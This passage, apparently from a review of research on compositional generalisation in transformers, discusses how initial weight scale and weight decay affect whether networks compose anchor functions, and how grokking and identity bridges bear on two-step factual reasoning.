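The researchers compared two-layer networks at rates of 0.5 and 0.8. In the copying network, the first layer merges the two anchors and passes the result to the last position in the row, which the key reaches only in the second layer. The researchers plotted the internal vectors of 10,000 rows after the first attention step and found that mirrored pairs lay close together. By that point the network has largely lost the difference between (3, 4) and (4, 3), so it gives them the same answer.

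In the composing network, the first layer copies the key to both anchors, so one position holds 50 and "subtract 8" while the other holds 50 and "subtract 2". The second layer brings both to the last position and combines them. The network handles the two operations in parallel, and neither receives the other's result. This works because the task consists only of additions and subtractions, but it would not be enough for "double, then add one", where the order matters. Computing the atomic functions separately is one half of a compositional solution as defined here. The task cannot test whether the network could also do the other half, which is to apply one function to the result of another.

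Further evidence comes from inputs that have the same answer. For example, a key of 36 with "subtract 2" twice and a key of 30 with "add 1" twice both give 32. Just before the final stage, the composing network's vectors for such inputs were nearly parallel. The copying network's vectors had little in common, so its final stage had to learn a separate link from each combination of key and pair to the answer.

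The composing network also arranged its number vectors in an orderly pattern, with steps of 3 in one direction and 4 in another. These steps come from the differences between anchors. "Add 5" and "add 1" differ by 4, "add 1" and "subtract 2" by 3, and "subtract 2" and "subtract 8" by 6. Raising the key by 4 while replacing "add 5" with "add 1" leaves the answer unchanged, so a network that relies on single anchors can benefit from such a pattern. With large initial weights, the number vectors had no visible order.

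### Four mappings or ten

The Shanghai group attributes the switch to complexity. A network with very small weights can't fit the data until its weights have grown, and they grow along a few directions first. In the table of number vectors, the strongest direction grew early in training, and the others grew only when they were needed to fit more of the data. The input weights of different neurons also lined up along a few shared directions. The researchers call this condensation, and it makes a wide layer behave like a much narrower one.

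The researchers argue that a network that adds complexity only as needed should find the simplest fit. Composing requires four mappings, one for each anchor. Copying requires ten, one for each of the four doubled anchors, such as (1, 1), and one for each of the six couples. The mislabelled pair raises the count for composing to five, which is still fewer than ten. A network with large initial weights already responds to its inputs in many different ways, so it can fit the data with small adjustments and has less need to learn what the pairs share.

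The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Condensation and composition appeared together, but the researchers did not produce either one without the other, so condensation could be a by-product of small weights rather than the reason the network composes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, extended the experiment. They dropped the mislabelled pair, held out both (3, 4) and (4, 3), and trained GPT-2 networks on a grid of initialisation rates and weight-decay strengths, with three runs per setting. They also measured how often a network gave the same answer when they reversed a held-out pair, whether or not the answer was right. Together these measures separate four outcomes:

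| Initial weights | Familiar pairs | Held-out pairs | Same answer in both orders? | What the network seems to have learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | poor | poor | – | individual inputs |
| Fairly large | good | poor | seldom | each ordered pair |
| Fairly small | good | poor | usually | each couple, ignoring order |
| Smallest | good | good | yes | each anchor |

Stronger weight decay moved networks in the same direction as smaller initial weights. With mild decay, the default rate of 0.5 fell in the middle of this range, where networks generalise to new inputs but have also stored the pairs. Testing only on held-out inputs would not have revealed the stored pairs.

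Researchers checked for intermediate results by blocking the second anchor's information inside a two-layer network. A key of 50 with "subtract 8" and a key of 44 with "subtract 2" both give 42 after the first step. The remaining vectors for such inputs were similar in networks that composed, but not in networks that had stored the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the complexity of a weight matrix across these outcomes by its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one direction, so a matrix that acts along a single direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that acts equally along ten has a stable rank of 10. The average stable rank fell from each outcome to the next, which fits the complexity explanation but is again only a correlation.

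### Language, longer sums and pictures

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* reports that, on SCAN and COGS, networks with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than those with large initial weights and weak decay at every amount of training data. On COGS with 20,000 examples, both kinds of network scored over 99 per cent on familiar sentence types but differed considerably on new combinations. The SCAN split was the easier "turn left" one, on which Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks had already done well. The researchers changed initial scale and decay together in these tests, so the results don't show which of them helped.

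PrOntoQA is an artificial data set in which a network judges whether a chain of deductions is correct. With large initial weights and weak decay, the number of training steps networks needed first rose as the data set grew, then fell. The researchers think that memorising becomes harder with every added example until the network can no longer store them all and has to find the rule. That would also explain why recurrent networks composed lookup tables so rarely when there were only 384 answers to store. Networks with small initial weights and strong decay learned faster and generalised better from the same amount of data.

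In another test, networks learned to add numbers up to 999 from examples that excluded sums in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. They generally handled the excluded sums well if they had small initial weights or strong weight decay, and imperfectly otherwise.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Medium on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code, with or without Wikipedia. Small initial weights led to better next-token prediction in both cases. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens on code alone, and after about 30 billion when the data included Wikipedia. The researchers see this as a sign that small weights suit reasoning, but next-token prediction depends on many abilities, and code differs from encyclopaedia articles in many ways besides the reasoning involved.

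Zhang and colleagues also tested image generators. In an earlier study, a generator trained on four combinations of colour, shape and size drew a small triangle when told to draw a small red circle. With smaller initial weights, it drew the circle. This result shows the effect of initial scale more clearly than the SCAN and COGS results do, because nothing else varied in the comparison.

### Small weights and the distribution of answers

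The complexity argument does not explain how gradient descent gets from small weights to single anchors, but Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) offer a mechanism in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*. They mixed two kinds of anchor in one training set. Anchors 11 to 20 add their own value to the key. For anchors 1 to 10, each combination of a key and two of these anchors has a random answer that the network can only memorise.

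With large initial weights (an initialisation rate of 0.3), a two-layer transformer learned the additions and the random answers at nearly the same speed, and its error on held-out pairs of adding anchors did not fall. With small initial weights (a rate of 0.8), it learned the additions much faster than the random answers, and its error on the held-out pairs fell as it learned the additions.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a network with tiny weights gives every answer about the same probability, whatever the input. The first updates to an anchor's vector then depend only on which answers tend to occur with that anchor. In a simplified network without attention,

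change in the vector of anchor s ∝ r · (P − 1/V) · W

where r is the share of the data that contains s, P lists how often each answer occurs with s, V is the number of possible answers, and W is a product of later weights that is the same for every anchor. The answers for anchor 20 are on average nine higher than those for anchor 11, so the two vectors soon move apart, and neighbouring anchors end up with similar vectors. The random answers have the same distribution for every memory anchor. Their vectors all receive the same push, and at first the network can hardly tell them apart.

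Yao and colleagues tested this with two tasks that had random answers. In one, the answers came from the same range for all anchors. In the other, the range depended on the anchors. The network learned the second task much faster, although neither involved composition. On this evidence, small initial weights speed up the learning of any anchor that shifts the distribution of answers. Adding a number shifts it, but not every operation does.

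Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a mix of PrOntoQA and simple children's stories, and the error on PrOntoQA fell faster than the error on the stories. PrOntoQA's token vectors were easier to tell apart, with an average cosine of 0.12 against 0.53 for the stories. But PrOntoQA is formulaic text, which a network may learn sooner whether or not it involves reasoning.

### Random permutations and a second meaning of γ

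*Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, a preprint that Sarwan Ali published in May 2026, replaces the additions with random permutations. Each of the eight anchors stands for a fixed random reshuffling of the 16 keys. This resembles the lookup-table task with 16 symbols instead of eight. The order of two permutations usually matters, so copying the mirrored pair no longer fits the data. Ali trained networks on 45 of the 64 ordered anchor pairs, each combined with every key (720 items), and tested them on the other 19 pairs (304 items).

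The networks are tiny, with two layers and roughly 100,000 weights, and most results are averages over three seeds. Random guessing among 16 keys would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so even the failed networks, whose accuracy of around 15 per cent Ali describes as chance, had learned something that carried over to new pairs.

Ali and the Shanghai group both use the symbol γ, but a higher γ means larger initial weights in Ali's work and smaller ones in the Shanghai group's. Ali's initial weights have a standard deviation of γ/√d. The Shanghai group sometimes confuses the two directions itself, and several captions in the 2024 paper swap large and small scales. The table converts both conventions to multiples of the usual standard deviation, 1/√d.

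| Work | γ | Initial weights, as a multiple of the usual size |
|---|---|---|
| *Initialization is Critical* (400 inputs) | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| *Initialization is Critical* (400 inputs) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *Initialization is Critical* (400 inputs) | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| *Critical Windows* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Critical Windows* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Critical Windows* | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ali first trained networks with every combination of six initial weight scales and six weight decay strengths. Without weight decay, accuracy on held-out pairs was between 13 and 17 per cent at every scale, so changing the initial scale was not enough by itself. Decay strengths of 0.0003 and 0.001 worked best, especially at scales of 0.8 to 1.1 times the usual size, and accuracy peaked at 90 per cent at a scale of 0.8. At scales of 0.7 and above, strengths of 0.003 or more reduced accuracy to the level without decay.

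A further experiment at a scale of 0.8, with eight seeds for each strength, shows that the useful range is narrow. It also measures condensation after a fifth of training by dividing the square of the sum of a matrix's singular values by the sum of their squares. The result is roughly the number of directions, out of 64, in which the matrix acts.

| Decay strength | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Directions in use |
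|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 42.4 |
| 0.0003 | 68.1% | 38.2 |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 32.5 |
| 0.003 | 28.1% | 25.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 21.6 |

Networks learned the compositional solution when condensation was moderate and failed to when it was weak or strong. This makes it less likely that condensation produces composition, though it doesn't directly contradict the Shanghai group, which applied a different measure to a different matrix.

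### Decay in one quarter of training

Ali then applied weight decay for only 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps, at four times the strength, so that the total decay was the same as with decay throughout. The initial scale was 0.8.

| When decay was on | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
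| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Applying weight decay in only one quarter of training thus worked as well as applying it throughout, provided it wasn't the first quarter. Shorter, stronger bursts with the same total decay gave a similar pattern, with 10 per cent accuracy for an early burst, 85 per cent for one in the middle and 50 per cent for a late one. The total amount of decay therefore does not determine the outcome.

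The gap between 93 and 91 per cent widened when Ali repeated the comparison with what appear to be the same settings. Weight decay in the middle window again scored high, at 94 per cent, but decay throughout training reached only 77 per cent, with a standard deviation of 27 over three seeds. Ali's introduction also lists decay in the last quarter of training as a failure, at 15 per cent, but the results section gives 74 per cent.

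The failure of early decay depends on very few steps at the start of training. Delaying the start of the 5,000-step window from step 0 to step 100 raised average accuracy from 15 to 61 per cent, with large differences between seeds. Starting it at step 400 raised average accuracy to 93 per cent. The change is abrupt, although 100 steps amount to about 18 passes through the 720 training items.

Ali concludes that decay has no effect at the very start because the network has not yet begun to favour either solution. However, the windows that start at steps 0 and 400 share 4,600 steps. If decay simply had no effect in the first 400 steps, the shared steps should have moved the network much of the way towards composition, and the first window should not have failed so completely. Decay at the very start may do harm, but later decay must then be able to repair it, because decay throughout training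 also includes the first steps. Alternatively, the steps just after 5,000 may be unusually important. Ali moved both ends of the window together, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Applying decay from step 0 to step 5,400 would be a simple test.

It is also unclear how strong the weight decay was. In the update rule that Ali gives, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With the stated values, decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only 6 per cent in total. That seems very little to determine which of two solutions the network learns, or to ruin one of them when the decay is a few times stronger. The code may apply decay without multiplying by the learning rate, and a replication would have to check this first.

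### Other optimisers, deeper networks and other tasks

The main experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Ali found the same ranking using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Accuracy was 99 per cent when decay came in the second quarter of training and 32 per cent when it came in the first. The timing of decay therefore matters even without Adam's rescaling.

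Weight decay throughout training reached only 52 per cent with SGD. Ali suggests that the decay keeps shrinking the compositional solution after the network has found it. But the learning rate was 0.1 for SGD and 0.003 for AdamW. If the published update rule is right, this made the same nominal decay about 33 times as strong with SGD, which would be a simpler explanation.

With four layers, applying weight decay during a window in the middle of training gave average scores of only 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for early decay and 15 per cent for decay throughout training. Of the nine runs with middle windows, four scored 65 per cent or more, three scored between 40 and 60, and two stayed below 20.

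Timing mattered less on two other tasks. In modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, the networks generalised almost perfectly whether weight decay was applied throughout training or for only half of it, starting after the first tenth. Limiting the decay delayed this from about step 700 to about step 3,500. On SCAN's "jump" split, every schedule failed, although the networks got between 49 and 57 per cent of the individual output symbols right. Ali concludes that timing can decide between two solutions only if training can reach both. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to apply to a new task, because nobody knows beforehand whether training can reach the compositional solution.

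### A theory of two speeds

Ali explains the timing with a simplified model that has two routes from input to answer:

output for key k and anchors i, j = Mᵢⱼ·k + cᵢⱼ·W₁·k

In the first route, each pair of anchors has its own matrix Mᵢⱼ, which can store that pair's answers. In the second, all pairs share the matrix W₁, and the number cᵢⱼ depends on the two anchors and on another shared matrix, W₂.

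The two routes learn at different speeds. The slope for Mᵢⱼ does not depend on the size of the other weights, so the stored answers develop at a rate independent of the initial scale. On the shared route, W₁ and W₂ multiply each other. While W₂ is small, changes to W₁ hardly affect the output, so the slope for W₁ is also small, and vice versa. Ali derives a rate for this route proportional to the square of the initial scale, so halving the initial weights makes it four times slower.

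According to this theory, the network first stores the answers, and weight decay then shrinks the matrices that store them. This brings back some error on the training items, which the shared route can learn to correct in their place. Decay would come too early if there was nothing yet to shrink, and too late if the error reaching the shared route had become too small for it to grow.

The model has no softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one) and no feed-forward layers, and its results hold only close to the initial weights. Ali acknowledges these limits, but the shared route has a more serious problem. It multiplies W₁·k by a single number, so for a given key, the vectors it produces for different pairs of anchors can differ only in length and sign. If it maps key 3 to key 7 for one pair, it can't map key 3 to key 12 for another. Eight random permutations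 require the same key to map to different keys for different pairs, so the route that is supposed to represent composition cannot perform the task.

The timing doesn't fit as well as Ali reports either. He puts the start of the useful period at 200 to 500 steps and its end at 12,000 to 15,000. By his formulas, at a scale of 0.8 the end should come about 100 times later than the start, at 20,000 steps or more, when training is over. The early-decay theorem covers only decay that stops before the useful period begins, so it doesn't apply to the window from step 0 to step 5,000. The difference in speed may well be real, but it doesn't explain the experiment in its present form.

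### Are smaller initial weights better?

The Shanghai group found that smaller initial weights favour composition, but Ali advises against making them too small. He trained 12 networks at each of several scales, with decay in a well-chosen window. At a scale of 1.1, all 12 scored at least 84 per cent on held-out pairs, with an average of 97. At 0.7, all 12 scored above 50, with an average of 85. At 0.5, the average was 64; four of the 12 stayed between 18 and 27 per cent, although some of the others reached 99. If scale made no difference, the chance that all four failures in these 36 runs would fall at the smallest scale is a little under one per cent, so the smallest weights probably did make composition less reliable.

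The two sets of experiments overlap less than the disagreement suggests. The smallest initial weights in Ali's 12-seed runs were half the usual size, while the Shanghai group's two-layer network that learned the compositional solution started with weights about a sixth of the usual size. Ali also used only one learning rate and a fixed number of training steps. If small weights mainly slow down the compositional solution, as his theory implies, some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with longer training.

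The tasks also differ in how the anchors affect the distribution of answers, which may matter more. In the additions, every anchor shifts the answers up or down, and Yao and colleagues attribute the early advantage of small initial weights to this shift. A random permutation only reshuffles the keys, so if all 16 keys are equally common, every anchor has the same distribution of answers. In the first stage of training, a network with small weights would then have as much trouble telling the permutations apart as it has telling apart the memory anchors in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Small initial weights may therefore help with additions without helping composition in general.

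None of these researchers has tested that explanation, and nobody appears to have published a reply to Ali or a replication of Ali's work. A direct test would train the same network on additions and on permutations, across the full range of initial scales, with enough steps for the slowest runs to finish.

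## Two-step facts: when a general mechanism replaces stored answers

Factual questions pose the same problem as the anchor tasks, but with thousands of items instead of a few operations. Answering "In which year was Barack Obama's wife born?" requires two facts, that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the result of the first step and the subject of the second. A model that works step by step can name her before it answers, but a model that answers directly must either store the whole combination as one fact or look up the two facts in sequence internally.

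### 40,000 invented facts

When a question is about real people, the answer may already have appeared in the network's training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. A relation is therefore a random lookup table, like those of Liška and colleagues, but with about 200 entries instead of eight.

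The training set contained all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-step facts built from only 38,000 of them, the practised facts. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, were never combined during training. Wang and colleagues then tested new combinations of practised facts and, separately, combinations of isolated facts. The second test resembles the one that Hupkes and colleagues made from tables t7 and t8, which appeared only individually in training.

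In one run, the training set had about 270,000 two-step facts, or 7.2 for every practised fact. The network fitted over 99 per cent of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2 per cent of the new combinations of practised facts correctly. Its accuracy on these combinations kept improving and came close to 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. That works out to about 23 passes through the data to fit the examples and more than 1,100 to generalise. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2021 on small algorithmic tasks. On isolated facts, the network still scored zero after two million steps.

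The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-step to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the network answered 96.7 per cent of the new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set, leaving almost no delay. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay, measured in passes through the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. However, raising the ratio also puts a larger share of all possible combinations into training. Each practised fact can be extended to a two-step fact in about 19 ways, so a ratio of 7.2 covers 38 per cent of the combinations and a ratio of 18 covers 95 per cent. Because the experiments raised the ratio and this coverage together, either could be responsible for the shorter delay.

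### From one lookup to two

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the trained network gets its answers. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer to show which entity that vector most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one internal vector with the corresponding vector from a different question to test whether the answer changes.

After grokking, the network handles an input such as "Barack, wife, born in" like this:

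1. The lower layers look up "Barack, wife" and leave Michelle at the position of the word "wife".
2. The position of "born in" carries that relation up to the fifth layer.
3. The upper layers combine the two, look up "Michelle, born in" and produce 1964.

When grokking began, the bridge entity, Michelle, could already be read from the fifth layer, but replacing her with someone else hardly affected the answer. The network computed the bridge entity but did not use it. Most likely it linked each three-part input directly to a stored answer. The second lookup developed during the long delay. Large language models seem to have a similar weakness. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites studies in which a model retrieves the right bridge entity but its higher layers often fail to use it.

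### The cost of storing answers

It is odd that a network which already fits its data should replace one working solution with another. Wang and colleagues borrow their explanation from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Training with weight decay minimises

error on the answers + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of the decay. A network that gives every correct answer can still lower its error by becoming more confident. For that it needs higher scores for the correct answers, which usually means larger weights and so a larger penalty. A circuit, meaning an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores, is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

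A simple case shows how this shifts the balance. Suppose two circuits add u and v to the score of the correct answer, and the squared weights they need are p²u² and q²v². For a fixed total score u + v, the penalty is smallest when

u / v = q² / p²

If the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large for the same score (q = 2p), the general circuit should end up four times as strong. Training can reach this ratio without losing accuracy on the training set. In Varma and colleagues' model, the less efficient circuit may remain in a weaker form or vanish, depending on how quickly scores grow when all the weights grow.

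For there to be a delay, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two ready-made lookup tables, a general one that was right on the test items and another that was wrong, and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, the test error never fell, and when they let both tables grow at the same speed, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient, but not that real networks meet them.

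Better evidence comes from two predictions by Varma and colleagues. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every added example, while a general one already covers new examples, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Below that amount, even a network that has already generalised should switch to memorising with further training. When they continued training such a network on a much smaller data set, its test accuracy collapsed. Close to the critical amount, they predicted and found networks that generalised late and only partly, in one case reaching 83 per cent test accuracy.

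For two-step facts, Wang and colleagues estimate efficiency by counting stored items. The memorising circuit stores every training example. The general circuit stores all single facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of each fact that serves as a second step. Applied to the world of 2,000 entities, their count gives:

| Two-step facts per practised fact | Items stored by memorising | Items stored for two lookups |
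|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | at most 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | at most 78,000 |
| 18 | 724,000 | at most 78,000 |

A higher ratio means that memorising requires storing more facts, which fits the shorter delay. Doubling the number of entities doubles both columns, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The finding about data size therefore contradicts Varma and colleagues less than it first appears to. They assumed that the general circuit would not have to store more as the dataset grew, whereas here it has to store more facts as entities are added.

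The count is a rough proxy for the size of the weights. Each two-step fact adds one item to the memorising circuit and at most one to the two-lookup circuit, so by this measure the two-lookup circuit is never larger, at any ratio. If memorising needs smaller weights below some ratio, that must be because of the parts that connect the two lookups, which the count leaves out.

Stronger weight decay did speed up generalisation, as the theory predicts. The published settings also fit the theory, because decay would need about as long to clear away stored answers as the network took to generalise. Each step shrinks a weight by 0.001 per cent, so if the learning rate stayed constant, a weight that was no longer useful would have lost about 13 per cent of its size by the time the network fitted the data, and 99.9 per cent by the time it generalised. More decay may not always help, since too much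 of it prevented composition in Ali's anchor experiments. Wang and colleagues think the optimiser also favours the more efficient circuit, but they varied only weight decay, not the optimiser.

### Why isolated facts fail as a second step

The need for two copies of each fact explains the zero on isolated facts. Suppose the network has seen "Michelle, born in, 1964" only by itself. The lower layers store this fact and can answer a direct question about it. But in the two-step question, the network identifies Michelle only at the fifth layer, after the lower layers have already run. The upper layers would need their own copy of her birth year, and no training example required them to store one. Wang and colleagues found that the fifth layer did contain the right bridge entity for isolated facts, so only the second step failed.

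When the first four layers were made to share their weights with the last four, any fact stored in the lower layers was also available in the upper ones. The network then learned to combine isolated facts too, though much more slowly than it learned to combine practised ones.

A second task needed no such change. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to determine which of two entities was older. The lower layers can do both lookups in parallel, and the upper layers only compare the results. After a long delay, an ordinary transformer got these comparisons right even for facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The optimiser and architecture were the same as before, so gradient descent can generalise to isolated facts in some tasks. Transformers have trouble when they must do one lookup after another in separate layers.

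### One entity in two roles

Where a fact is stored may not be the only obstacle. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned pretrained language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and birthplaces, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Of 693 such chains, 450 also appeared in training as two-step questions with answers. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts. They learned these facts and combined them well when they could write out the intermediate name. When they had to answer directly, they scored at chance. In the two smaller models, the error was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

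This result fits Wang and colleagues' account, because the 243 chains consist of isolated facts and the training set had only one two-step fact for every three single ones. But Balesni and colleagues also tried to store the facts in the right order, by training the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second into layers 12 to 24, and the direct answers hardly improved. This staged training also damaged the recall of single facts, so it is not a clean test. Still, if the order of storage were the only problem, facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, and the original models should have scored around 50 per cent.

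Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two roles of the bridge entity. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from the sentence "Russ is married to Hay", and to respond to "Hay" as an input from the sentence "Hay was born in Showing". Nothing in the training data forces the internal vector that leads to the output "Hay" to resemble the one that the input "Hay" creates. Csordás and colleagues found this kind of fault in CTL++, where one symbol had two representations.

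The models did better when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Python, for example, Llama could sometimes directly name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and answered about 20 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. No text links the fictional person to the answer, so this is good evidence that the model combined facts it had learned separately, although it did so less than a third of the time when it could presumably recall both. Llama also scored above zero when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence because the model could have learned to associate the person with the city directly.

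### Training a network to repeat a name

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to remove the mismatch by adding trivial examples in which the network is given the bridge entity and has to repeat it. The rest of the training set contained only single facts, so every two-step question was new to the network. GPT-2-style networks failed without the added examples, but with them answered nearly every question in the simplest version of the task, which has one relation for each step.

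The success does not require two steps. Lin and colleagues got similar results from a much simpler model, which gives each input symbol a row of scores and adds the rows:

scores for the question (a, r₁, r₂) = W[a] + W[r₁] + W[r₂]

Here a is the person, r₁ and r₂ are the relations, b is the bridge entity and c is the answer. Such a model cannot look up b first and then use it. Gradient descent steers it towards the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of W. A table with one person, one bridge entity and one answer is enough to show the effect of the repetitions.

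| Input | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (first fact) | x (never trained) |
| b | 1 (repetition) | 1 (second fact) |

The nuclear norm is 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the table with the smallest norm links a directly to c. Without the repetition, b's score for b is also free. The norm is then 2 whether both free entries are 0 or both are 1, so minimising it does not favour the link. Lin and colleagues prove a full version of this for many entities, in which the model answers all the new two-step questions correctly with the repetitions and none of them without.

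They call the result a shortcut. It passes the test but is not a compositional solution as defined here, and it breaks down when each person has several first relations, such as a spouse, a boss and a teacher. In the additive model, "boss" changes a given city's score by the same amount for everybody, so it does poorly at picking out the birthplace of one person's boss. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations grew to nine, in the additive model, in GPT-2 and in small networks with the designs of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma.

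Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the accuracy in GPT-2. The network's internal vectors for "a, r₁" also moved towards those for b, as expected if the network computes the first step. The evidence for this shift is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but it agrees with what the Shanghai group, which includes Xu, found with anchors.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in large pretrained models. After fine-tuning the models on single facts, they left the first relation out of the question, asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. Fine-tuning had clearly raised the probability of the author's birthplace when the models had newly learned to answer the full question, but only slightly when they still got it wrong. This suggests that direct links contribute to the correct answers, but a model that had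 also learned the two steps could show the same pattern.

### Generalising without the long delay

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a two-lookup circuit and the late rise in accuracy do not always appear together, although they should if generalisation means that the circuit has replaced stored answers. They trained transformers that share weights across layers on a world of the same size as Wang and colleagues'. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became readable in the middle layers for combinations of isolated facts, but the answers settled only after a million steps.

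In another run, He and colleagues added training examples that combined the isolated facts with practised ones, in both the first and the second position. The network succeeded within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was readable whenever the network answered correctly. They conclude that the mechanism forms early for well-practised facts and extends to the remaining facts during the long delay. Wang and colleagues' run at a ratio of 18, which generalised without a delay, is consistent with this.

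When He and colleagues added examples with isolated facts only in the second position, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity did not become readable in the middle layers. They call this "fake" grokking. A late rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network performs two lookups. A readable bridge entity is not proof either, because Wang and colleagues found one in a network that was still answering from memory.

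He and colleagues also taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. A network with the readable bridge could immediately use a new fact as the first step. It could not use one as the second step without much more training, even though it had found the right bridge entity. Where facts are stored does not easily explain this difference, since all the layers share the same weights. The difference fits the suspicion that the network represents the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. The "fake" networks learned the new facts but could not combine them at all. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers with shared weights.

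### Current language models

Tests on real facts have to rule out shortcuts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without using the year or the Olympics. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

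In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on new questions that combine facts unlikely to appear together in ordinary text, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. A two-step question has one link between facts and a three-step question has two. If each link succeeded independently 60 per cent of the time, Gemini would get 36 per cent of the three-step questions right, close to its actual 34. The same calculation gives about 10 per cent for Opus 4, compared with its actual 7. Large models can therefore combine facts without writing down intermediate steps, but not reliably.

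The scores are not enough to tell how the models do it. Lin and colleagues summarise *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) as finding that the answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. This challenges the picture of one lookup followed by another, and would fit a direct link better. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-step circuits operating alongside shortcuts. Du and colleagues' small transformers also combined computed steps with stored exceptions.

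*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results from models with up to eight billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens of general text. The models were given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent accuracy. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50 per cent, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The models did not have to retrieve any facts from their weights, so the difficulty lay in connecting the facts. Gemini's higher score may come from larger scale or additional training, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

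### Stored facts arranged as a map

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that store facts in a more useful form than the table entries discussed so far, which are of no use until something looks them up. The facts are the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has many arms of equal length around a central node. The network memorises every connection in both directions, and for some arms it also learns the complete route from the centre to the tip. In the test, it receives the tip of another arm and has to produce the route from the centre to that tip.

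The hard part is choosing the first node after the centre. Every arm starts at the centre, so the network can choose correctly only if it knows which arm ends at the given tip. A network that stored a table of connections would have to trace the arm back from the tip, one lookup after another, before writing anything. The researchers designed the task so that nothing in training teaches these lookups one at a time, and they argue that the time needed to learn them all at once should grow exponentially with the length of the arm. Yet transformers and Mamba, a different type of sequence model, both succeeded on very large graphs.

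The explanation lies in how the network stores the connections. Write Φ(u) for the vector that represents node u. The network can score a possible connection between u and v in two ways:

plain storage: Φ(u)ᵀ · W · Φ(v)

geometric storage: Φ(u)ᵀ · Φ(v)

In plain storage, the vectors are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W contains the list of connections. Geometric storage doesn't need this list, because connected nodes have similar vectors. As a result, nodes a few connections apart are also closer to each other than to the rest of the graph. If all the nodes of an arm have similar vectors, a single comparison between the tip and the centre's neighbours identifies the right arm.

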